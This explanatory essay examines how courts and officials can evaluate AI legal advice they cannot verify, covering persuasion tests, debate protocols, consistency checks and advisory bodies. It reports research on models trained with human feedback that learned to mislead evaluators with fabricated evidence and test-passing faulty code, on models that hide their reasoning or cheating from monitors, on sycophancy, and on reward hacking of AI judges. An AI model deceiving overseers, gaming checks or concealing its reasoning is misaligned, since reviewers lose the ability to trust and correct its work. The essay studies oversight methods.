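The American law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), argued that we should judge an AI by how persuasive its opinions are and ignore the process that produced them. In his "John Henry test", an AI and, say, ten average judges would write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts such as retired judges would assess them without knowing which came from the AI. If the AI persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge did, it would be good enough to draft opinions, and eventually to decide cases. He limited the test to questions of law, because finding facts takes different skills.

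Volokh prefers to test whether an opinion persuades rather than whether it is correct, because people disagree about what is correct and one person may find several answers defensible. Each panelist can report whether an opinion persuaded her of its result, whatever her view of the law, so the test works for vague standards as well as clear rules. That helps in cases like the car-accident experiment, where the designers and the researchers who reran it disagreed about the right answer. Volokh also expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to trained persuaders. He asks how people could sensibly call an adviser bad at judging if its judgments keep persuading them.

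A panelist could sensibly say this if she knew the adviser would have been just as convincing for the other side. In Volokh's design, the AI writes the best opinion it can for every possible outcome and submits the one it estimates is most likely to persuade. Suppose the law favors a tenant, but the only sound argument for the tenant runs through six statutes, and eight of the ten panelists cannot follow it. The argument for the landlord is simple, attractive and wrong. An AI built to pass the test will find for the landlord, because finding for the tenant would lose it eight votes. So an AI that reasons better than the panel can score lower by giving the right answer.

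Volokh similarly accepts that when appeal judges have to predict how a new legal rule will work in practice, as they often do, an AI's arguments might persuade the panel only because the panel's own predictions are wrong. He still considers the test the best measure available, since people already choose human judges by whether their opinions persuade. This is a fair defence as long as the AI and the judges argue about equally well. If the AI argues much better, some of its lead will come from skill at arguing, and the panel can't tell how much.

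A court could measure the problem by giving half the panel the AI's opinion for the tenant and the other half its opinion for the landlord. If nearly everyone agreed with the opinion they had read, their agreement would be almost no evidence that the opinion was correct.

### How often persuasion leads to the right answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well explanations help people who cannot verify an answer. They showed 125 high school graduates an AI's answers to problems from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. Participants generally knew enough to read an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The study's accuracy figures imply these rates:

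| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The answers they accepted were correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% for answers picked at random and 59% when people read arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, because people who saw the full reasoning judged just as accurately overall, and with 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be due to chance. In every format, people did only slightly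 better than guessing.

AI can also argue more persuasively than the best human persuaders, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online survey participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and who could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted it 4.6 points more than they did.

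The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached with the AI's help. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at recognizing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

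Judges would probably do better than survey participants, since they have legal training, hear from both sides and can look things up. The experts in this experiment did the persuading, so the results don't show how easily an AI would persuade an expert. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a judge may sign the ruling the day after she reads the memo, before the effect has had time to fade. Courts could try limiting how many claims an AI memo makes, which might make the memo less persuasive and would leave her fewer claims to check.

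### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, this process can teach a model to produce them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training language models on human feedback can teach them to mislead the people who evaluate their work. They trained one model to answer questions about passages several thousand words long, and another to write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program. After the training, evaluators approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the work was barely more likely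 to be correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The reading model had started to select misleading evidence or make it up. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to run, even when it was faulty.

No one had asked either model to mislead anyone. Both models were small and are now old, so the result may not carry over to current systems. But the evaluators were in much the same position as the court staff in Los Angeles, who have about four minutes per file. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. Law has no such check for contested questions, so training in legal argument probably depends more on what raters find convincing.

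People also tend to approve of advisers who agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 14.7% of the time after the user disagreed. It also reports that people trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased. Making a model friendlier can add to the problem. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to be warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals when users stated a false belief. A judge who wants an independent opinion should therefore ask for it before revealing which way she is leaning. If she reveals her leaning first and the AI follows it, the AI's memo is unlikely to list it among the reasons.

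### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text were a complete record of what produced the answer, a reviewer could search it for a bad motive or a guess. Researchers test whether it is complete by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a complete record would mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may mention hints more often, but a reviewer would need evidence of that.

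Training can make reasoning less faithful. Google's report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have greatly overestimated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already advised against strong pressure of this kind in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), after a model penalized for writing about cheating learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

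A court could make the same mistake. Suppose it rejected every draft that mentioned a defendant's appearance, and the supplier trained its model to avoid rejections. The model might stop mentioning appearance and still be influenced by it. A reviewer who finds a bad reason in a model's reasoning has useful evidence against the advice, but one who finds none has learned much less.

Reviewers may not see the AI's actual reasoning. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of it. They also cite a study in which people who saw a single explanation trusted it equally whether or not it was faithful.

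Changing the facts is a better test of what drives an AI's answers than reading its explanations. In the landlord's case, a clerk could change day 41 to day 20 and ask the AI again. If it still orders the landlord to return the deposit, the missed deadline did not decide the case. The car-accident experiment did this on a larger scale, and GPT-5's responses to the changed facts are better evidence of why it ruled as it did than its written opinions are.

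This test works better on an AI than on a human judge, because a clerk can give the altered case to an AI that has no record of the first version. But the test can reveal only the influences that someone thinks to vary.

### Judges rationalize too

Human judges' reasons aren't always faithful either. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character strongly affected how judges ruled, but none of them mentioned it. Volokh adds that people often can't tell why they believed a witness or used their discretion in a particular way, and then offer explanations they hope will persuade. He wants an AI judge to give the best justification for its result, whether or not that justification describes how it reached the result.

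An appeal court examines the ruling and the record, and it normally doesn't investigate what the judge was thinking. A sound ruling for a tenant survives an appeal even if the judge privately dislikes landlords. If a judge's stated reasons need only be sound, it seems odd to require that an AI's also be faithful, meaning that they are the reasons that actually led to its advice.

This argument is convincing when the law settles the outcome. The tenant should get his deposit back because day 41 is too late, however the AI reached that answer. The argument is less convincing when the law allows a range of outcomes. Suppose sound reasons exist for any sentence between four and six years, and an AI recommends six for defendants with foreign-sounding names and four for everyone else. It could justify each sentence well enough to survive an appeal, although the overall pattern would be discriminatory.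 A court could discover this by comparing many sentences, or by rerunning the cases with the names changed, but not by reading the reasons one case at a time. The argument also assumes that appeal judges can recognize sound reasons, which they may be unable to do if the AI reasons better than they do.

### The right outcome for the right reason

Some critics think sound reasons and the right outcome are not enough. The philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), argues that a court shouldn't replace human judges with an AI even if its rulings matched theirs word for word. He imagines a "syntax monster" that knows every pattern in every existing text and can predict exactly what a human judge would write. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, it can truthfully cite only patterns in texts, and Afrouzi thinks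 Tom could reasonably laugh and leave.

The same monster could replace an economist, because a market forecast needs only to be accurate. A judge's decision needs a *normative* basis, a reason about what ought to happen. Afrouzi's standard for such a reason is very low. Even a judge who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets it, because "the rule requires it" at least attempts to justify the order. He argues that an AI can't meet it, because every AI built along current lines decides by correlation, so any justification it gives, however good, was not the basis of its decision.

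Afrouzi admits that juries raise a powerful objection to his argument, since they don't explain their verdicts and jurors may vote the same way for different reasons. He allows that he may have to exclude jury trials. His claim about correlation seems even more open to attack. When critics reply that a judge's decisions also come from mindless events, the firing of neurons, he answers that the reasons exist at a higher level, in the conscious thinking that neurons produce. A defender of AI can give the same answer and say that correlations are the mechanism by which an AI applies a rule. Afrouzi replies that computer processes reduce to what happens in their circuits, whereas human reasoning does not reduce to brain activity, but many philosophers would dispute at least one of these claims.

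Developers also train models to do more than continue a text in the most likely way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how they try to instill principles such as fairness, and compares this to a judge choosing among several outcomes that precedent allows. Such training doesn't guarantee that a model acts on the principles. But if an AI's rulings change whenever the legal rule changes, in the way the new rule requires, and are unaffected by anything the rule makes irrelevant, there is a good case that they are based on the rule. Afrouzi could rightly answer that a perfect syntax monster would pass the same tests, but then no ruling an AI could write would count against his view, which would depend entirely on a contested theory of what goes on inside the machine.

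Afrouzi's argument is about AI judges, and it has less force against AI advisers. A human judge who reads the AI's reasons and accepts them on their merits supplies the normative basis for the decision herself. Afrouzi objects that reviewing each case afresh would make the AI's decision redundant, and that overworked judges would be tempted simply to approve it. The worry about overworked judges is realistic, but the redundancy objection seems overstated, because confirming a good argument often takes much less time than finding one. However, a judge cannot accept an argument on its merits if she cannot follow it.

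### Disclosing the AI's role

Some legal scholars want judges who use AI to give more reasons than usual. A judge would disclose which tool she used, at what stage, what she asked it, which passages it wrote and whether it changed her mind. She might also have to explain how the tool works. UNESCO's guidelines for courts recommend some of this disclosure and explanation. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to learn what part the system played.

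Disclosing how the judge used the AI seems worthwhile, especially if she attaches the memo and her question. The losing party could then look for mistakes in the memo and for hints in the question, and an appeal court could see what the judge had read. But she may not know whether the memo changed her mind unless she wrote down a tentative view before opening it. Disclosure also takes time, which a busy court may not have.

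Explaining the system is harder to defend. Few judges could accurately explain how a language model works, and a general description wouldn't tell a landlord why he lost. Even a mostly accurate explanation may not help. In an exploratory analysis in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people had 20 practice rounds with feedback and tried to predict an AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Only the group with fully correct explanations predicted better than chance. Explanations of large models are usually approximations, so a court that attached one to every ruling might mislead people into thinking they understood the system.

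A record of the exact model version, the documents and the question would be more useful than the AI's stated reasons, because a losing party could run the case again with one fact changed and see whether the advice changes.

### Explanations simpler than the reasoning

Suppose the AI's full argument for reconciling the precedents in the trust memo takes 400 steps, and no lawyer can follow all of it. The judge asks for a version she can understand, and the AI gives her one page.

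If the page contains everything the conclusion needs, she can check the page and ignore the 400 steps, even though she could not have found the argument herself. If the page leaves out something essential, she can't tell whether it is a fair summary, because she would have to compare it with the argument she cannot follow. Her only basis for believing it is then whatever evidence she has that the AI is reliable.

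She may not know which of these situations she is in. The word "therefore" can hide an essential gap, and a model trained on people's approval may be good at writing prose that makes such gaps hard to notice. She could ask the AI to number its steps and mark each one that depends on something it has left out. This would show her where to look, provided the AI marks the steps honestly and completely.

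She can also test what the explanation implies. Suppose the page claims that courts excuse a missing signature when the person who made the trust had already approved the same change in writing. The judge could ask a clerk to find ten relevant decisions that were made after the AI's training ended and that it could not have looked up. The clerk would give her the facts without the results, and she would use the principle to predict each result. If a mistaken principle had an even chance of matching each result, it would match all ten only about once in a thousand tries. Ten correct predictions would be good evidence that the principle describes how courts decide, even though she had not followed the 400 steps.

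But another principle might fit the same ten decisions and favor the son. To rule that out, or to be sure that nothing in the mother's trust makes the principle inapplicable, she might still need the steps that the AI left out.

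## Using AI systems to check one another

A judge who can't follow an AI's 400-step argument could ask a second AI to look for a mistake. If the second AI reports that step 212 relies on a decision that a higher court later reversed, she can look up the reversal in a few minutes, even though she would never have found it herself. She might be able to supervise advisers that reason better than she does, as long as they expose each other's errors and she can recognize an error when one of them points it out.

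Adversarial trials depend on much the same hope. Each side's lawyers look for weaknesses in the other side's case, and a judge or jury decides between expert witnesses who know far more about the subject. But a skilled lawyer sometimes wins a case that ought to lose. Two copies of one AI would be equally skilled, though they might overlook the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that copies of a model tend to err on the same questions.

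### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two AIs and a human judge. Both AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, in which each can attack the weakest point in the other's case. The judge then decides which AI said more that was true and useful, and developers can train the AIs by rewarding the winner. The proposal is mainly a way to train honest advisers, which could later answer questions without a debate, but a court could also have two AIs debate a particular case.

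Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that it expects to change the traveler's mind. If the first AI switches to Hawaii halfway through, it loses, because it has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The AIs don't need to list everything in favor of each place, because each has a reason to use its best argument, so the arguments it leaves out are probably weaker.

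Debate between AIs depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as something to test. Their design also differs from courtroom practice in two ways meant to favour the truth. The AIs choose which answers to defend, and may both defend the same one, whereas a lawyer has to argue for the client. An AI can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points.

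### From 9,000 pages to one clause

Suppose a builder who finished a county hospital seven months late sues the county for $4 million, blaming the delay on late design changes. The file has 9,000 pages. Two AI systems give opposite answers, one that the county owes the money and the other that it owes nothing.

The second AI challenges what it considers the weakest point, the builder's notice to the county, rather than the cause of the delay or the cost figures. The contract requires the builder to notify the county of any claim within 21 days, and the second AI says the builder never did. The first AI produces a letter from day 15. The second points out that the builder sent this letter to the architect. The first cites clause 3, which lets the architect receive notices for the county, and the second replies that clause 3 makes an exception for claims for extra payment. The judge can now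 check that reply by reading one sentence in clause 3.

If the exception is there, the builder loses, because the claim can't succeed without proper notice. The judge has checked this directly and can ignore most of the file. If the exception isn't there, she has learned only that one objection failed. To conclude that the county owes $4 million, she has to assume that the second AI would have raised a better objection if one existed. This check is indirect, and it is only as reliable as the second AI's search for objections.

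### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a simple program that can make only quick checks. If a single AI presents an answer with evidence, the program can judge problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to verify even if they are hard to find, as in sudoku. If two AIs debate, the program can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, many harder problems, such as working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players played perfectly.

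For example, suppose one AI says there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the other says this is wrong. The first must then say how many there are in each half of the range. If its total was false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and the other AI says which. The first AI then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 splits, only one number is left, and the program checks whether it is prime. The program never counts the primes, but an AI that lies about the total will lose to an opponent that can count them.

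The theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly, with as much computing power as they need, and that the judge rules correctly on the final point. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, because real AIs will miss some objections and real people will get some final points wrong. They worry especially that a person who already believes something false may keep believing it whatever the other AI says.

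### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-number debate, the honest AI can always identify which half to challenge. In December 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a problem from debate experiments in which the honest side can't identify which part to challenge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that its argument contains a flaw neither side can find with reasonable effort. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*.

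Suppose an official at an agency is deciding whether to allow two supermarket chains to merge. One AI says that prices won't rise and supports this with 200 claims about local markets, all of which must be true for its argument to work. The other AI has good reason to think that the conclusion is false, because prices rose after most similar mergers. But each of the 200 claims looks plausible, and testing any one of them would take a week. If only one claim is false and the second AI challenges one at random, it has a 1 in 200 chance of picking the false one. The official sees a detailed argument and an opponent who can't say what is wrong with it, which is also what she would see if all 200 claims were true.

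In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the AIs have to write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge, so the debates lose the advantage of narrowing the dispute to one point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design that still narrows the dispute but changes the critic's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, rather than having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and debate that claim in the same way. If neither AI can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

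In the merger case, the estimator might give each of the 200 claims a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 13%. To rebut this, the prover has to show that 99% is the wrong number for a particular claim, which it can't reliably do unless it has information about the claim that the estimator lacks. Showing that the claim is very likely true isn't enough, because the 99% estimate already implies that.

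Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument without needing much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can win too, but only with a *stable* argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of the claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The 200-claim argument is unstable even if every claim is true, since raising the probability of each claim from 99% to 99.9% would raise the probability of the conclusion from 13% to 82%. The prover would do better to compare the merger with 30 earlier ones, because a mistake about one or two of them would matter little. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors corrected this in the version dated July 2026.

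If the prover has no stable argument, it loses even if its answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense for an agency considering a new pesticide, which can refuse approval until it has better evidence. It makes less sense in a lawsuit, where rejecting the daughter's argument about the trust means that the son wins. When facts remain in doubt, courts rule against the party with the burden of proof. But the hard step in the trust memo is a question of law, and a judge can't normally decide that by saying that neither side proved it.

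### When the last point is as hard as the first

Debate can narrow some disputes without making them easier to judge. Suppose two AIs debate whether a shop took reasonable care to clean up a spill. They quickly agree that a customer dropped a bottle at 2:10, that two employees were on duty, and that one of them mopped the floor at 2:31. They still disagree about whether 21 minutes was too long, which is hardly easier to decide than the original question. The theorem assumes that the judge rules correctly on the final point, but people may disagree about whether a question like this has a correct answer.

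A standard with several factors creates a different problem. In the car-accident experiment, two AIs could agree about where the crash happened and where both people lived, but disagree about how much each fact should count. Refuting one point doesn't settle such a case, because the others may outweigh it. Irving and colleagues see a similar difficulty with arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that each AI state its confidence in each point, and that its opponent be allowed to attack a point only if that confidence is too high, though they want experiments before anyone relies on this. The suggestion would work for a question like whether a witness saw the crash. It is less clear what overconfidence would mean when the question is how much a shared home state should count, unless the law has already fixed its weight.

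When a decision depends on values, such as whether to save the rare fish, debate can correct the cost figures but does not settle the choice. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could reasonably trust debate to tell a cat from a dog but doubt it on complex moral questions. One reason for doubt is that arguments may not persuade people to give up mistaken moral views.

Irving and colleagues also propose that the human judge reward an AI for admitting it can't answer, provided it successfully defends that admission. One AI could argue that existing law doesn't settle whether 21 minutes was too long, and its opponent would have to produce a precedent that does. If the opponent failed, the judge would have some reason to think the choice was hers to make.

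### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early work in which short debates about a reading passage didn't help people who hadn't read all of it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) then found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. This was true of skilled human debaters but not of GPT-4. In these experiments the debaters knew more than the judges but didn't necessarily reason better. Hiding text is a convenient way to imitate a gap in reasoning, but revealing a decisive passage is probably easier than explaining a decisive inference.

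In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical, to judge whether factual claims were true, for example about how well cloth masks filter particles. The participants weren't experts, but the AIs (both GPT-4o) had scientific sources to quote, and participants could question them over three rounds. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. People with mainstream views were much more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser (71.1% against about 56%). For skeptics, the difference (69.0% against 64.3%) was small enough to be due to chance.

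The single adviser was especially harmful when it argued for the wrong answer to people who had started out right. About half of them ended up wrong. But the researchers had told the adviser which side to take, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this can make a single adviser look artificially weak. A court's adviser would usually be trying to give the right answer, so debate might improve on it by much less.

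Carro and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden documents. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development that few people know well. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger planes never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but the percentages imply that only 92 people judged these debates. That gives a margin of error of about ten points, so their accuracy after the debates may have been no better than chance.

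Groups did better. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. If the same is true of judges, an appeal court that used AI debates should probably record each judge's view before they discuss the debate.

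Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people choose the culprit in detective stories they hadn't read, based on AI debates about them. The AIs weren't supposed to invent facts. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that it kept returning to. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the techniques may have less effect on average. But training an AI to win debates would also select for techniques that sway judges.

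In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. When the model worked alone, it learned to convince the judge more often while its answers got worse. Adding an AI critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at about 75% instead of 73%, and then held up. But in early trials the critics won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge mistook length for quality. The researchers fixed this by limiting critics to 150 words or fewer, which also kept them from explaining subtle objections properly.

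A court may need only one critique, not a full debate. Elasky and colleagues tested debates on programming and logic puzzles, again with weaker AIs as judges. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. If people respond similarly, a human judge could get most of the value from one page of objections to each memo, provided she had time to check them. Court staff with four minutes per file often would not have that time.

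None of these experiments had real judges decide legal questions. Posner and Saran cite a study in which GPT-4o accurately predicted the outcomes of real cases after reading AI-written arguments for both sides, but the AI was the judge in that study. The experiments also had to use questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments in which nobody can find the flaw.

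### Finding contradictions without knowing the answer

A reviewer can catch some errors without judging any part of the argument. If an AI says that Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, a reviewer who doesn't know Argentina's real chances can still tell that at least one number is wrong, because a team can't win without getting through. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a general method on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a certain way, whatever those answers are, and then test whether the AI's answers are related in that way.

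Researchers tried this method on Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board makes no difference to who is winning. Leela usually gave rotated positions similar ratings, but in rare cases its estimate of a player's chances changed drastically. A beginner could see that Leela had made a mistake, though not which of the two ratings was wrong.

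For their bail test, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and wrote ten variations of each, changing the number of earlier crimes or whether the arrest was for a felony or a misdemeanor. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to one with a worse record who was otherwise identical. The model is now very old, and the rate for a current one could be much lower. But the test would work the same way on an AI that was better than any judge at deciding bail.

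A clerk could run a similar check on a recommended prison sentence. Suppose an AI adviser recommends 30 months for a burglary. The clerk adds one fact, that the defendant had been caring for a disabled brother, and asks again in a new session. The AI now recommends 36 months. If the brother can only count in the defendant's favor, the two answers can't both be right. The test doesn't show whether the proper sentence is 30 months, 36 or neither, but the clerk can tell the judge not to rely on either figure until someone has found out why the recommendation went up.

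The word "only" matters because many facts in law can count both ways. A drug addiction may make a defendant less blameworthy but more likely to reoffend, so an AI that adds six months to the sentence because of it may not be contradicting itself. Whoever designs the check has to know which way a fact should push the answer, even if she doesn't know the answer. This is often simple for numerical policy advice. An official can ask, in separate sessions, for a fuel tax's revenue in each region and in the whole country, and see whether the regional figures add up to the total.

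A second AI could search the first one's advice for contradictions that a clerk would take months to find. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large contradictions in the chess engine Leela when a program searched for them as when they tried positions at random. But an AI that passes one kind of check may still fail others. When they told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but contradictions between different wordings of the same question didn't fall. A developer who trained a model on a court's published list of checks might therefore remove only the contradictions those checks detect, so a court should keep some of its checks secret.

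### Asking the same question again

The simplest check is to ask the AI the same question again, word for word. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized 500 US federal appeals that had split the judges two to one, including arguments for both sides. They asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how they weighed the arguments.

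Those models are out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current ones. Newer models can be very consistent when the law points clearly one way, as GPT-5 was in the car-accident case, but they still vary on other tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 16 models grade other AIs' answers to general questions and then grade them again. Their average repeatability was 0.943 out of 1 on an easier set and 0.911 on a harder one, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 0.98 on both. The best current models probably contradict themselves less often than GPT-4o did on close legal questions, but how much less often is unknown.

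Human judges vary too. *Man and Machine* cites studies in which some judges decided randomly assigned asylum cases very differently from others. With an AI, though, a clerk can measure the variation in a few minutes by asking about the trust dispute in 20 separate sessions. If the AI favors the daughter 12 times and the son 8 times, the judge should distrust the memo's confident tone. The split may also mean the question is close. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas varied most where several judgments were plausible.

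Twenty identical answers are much harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent model on the 500 appeals, but it agreed with the court only 53% of the time. It must therefore have chosen the losing side all 20 times on more than 180 questions. Some of those answers may have been right, since a dissenting judge had reached the same result, but their consistency was no evidence of that. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) likewise found that models reading contracts were consistent partly because they repeated the same wrong answer.

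An AI that denied bail to everyone would pass the bail test, because it would never release a suspect with a worse record after jailing one with a better record. Passing many different checks rules out many kinds of mistake, and an adviser that has passed them is safer to rely on than one that has failed. But an AI that applies a mistaken principle in the same way to every case can still pass them all. If the trust memo's reconciling principle is wrong, the AI could still give the judge the same answer each time she repeats her question, and change that answer in the expected direction whenever she changes the facts.

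## How an AI adviser differs from a human advisory body

Long before AI, officials relied on advice they couldn't check. A health minister who can't interpret a clinical trial still has to decide about the drug. She usually consults a group of experts, under rules about who they are, what they must disclose and who can see them disagree. Those rules help her judge the advice by more than its content. Only some of them would work for an AI adviser, but officials can run tests on an AI that no group of people would sit through.

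### Human advisers and the rules around them

The Conseil d'État is France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. The government must get its opinion on every bill before the cabinet adopts it, but doesn't have to follow that opinion. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets rules for hundreds of committees through which outsiders advise federal agencies. A law clerk is usually a recent law graduate who spends a year or two researching cases and drafting opinions for one judge.

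| | Conseil d'État, as adviser | US federal advisory committee | Law clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | Mostly career members, some from outside | Outsiders whose views must be "fairly balanced" | Someone the judge picks |
| Interests | Members declare them | Individual experts disclose their finances, while others openly represent a group | The clerk stays out of cases that involve a conflict |
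| Disagreement | Members debate in private and issue one opinion | Usually visible in open meetings and recorded votes | The clerk tells the judge in private |
| Who sees the advice | The government, which since 2015 has published most opinions on bills | In most cases, anyone | The judge and her staff |
| Removal | Rare in practice | The agency can usually dismiss members | The judge can dismiss the clerk |

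In November 2020, a US advisory committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted that a single favorable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted that it could. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned in protest. One of the three had not voted because he had worked on a trial of the drug. A member of Congress who knew nothing about neurology could learn from this that nearly all the voting specialists had agreed, that a member with a conflict of interest had stayed out of the vote, and that three members had objected strongly enough to give up a prestigious post.

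These indirect checks can fail. Many members of the Conseil d'État trained at the same elite school for civil servants, so their agreement may partly reflect what they learned there. An official who can dismiss careless advisers can also dismiss unwelcome ones. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and appointed new ones.

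A law clerk needs fewer formal rules because the judge usually knows more law, and the clerk's main advantage is having spent more time with the file. The judge can ask questions, reread the important pages, and learn over several months what kinds of mistakes the clerk makes. This daily contact would help her much less if she couldn't follow the clerk's reasoning.

### What changes when the adviser is an AI

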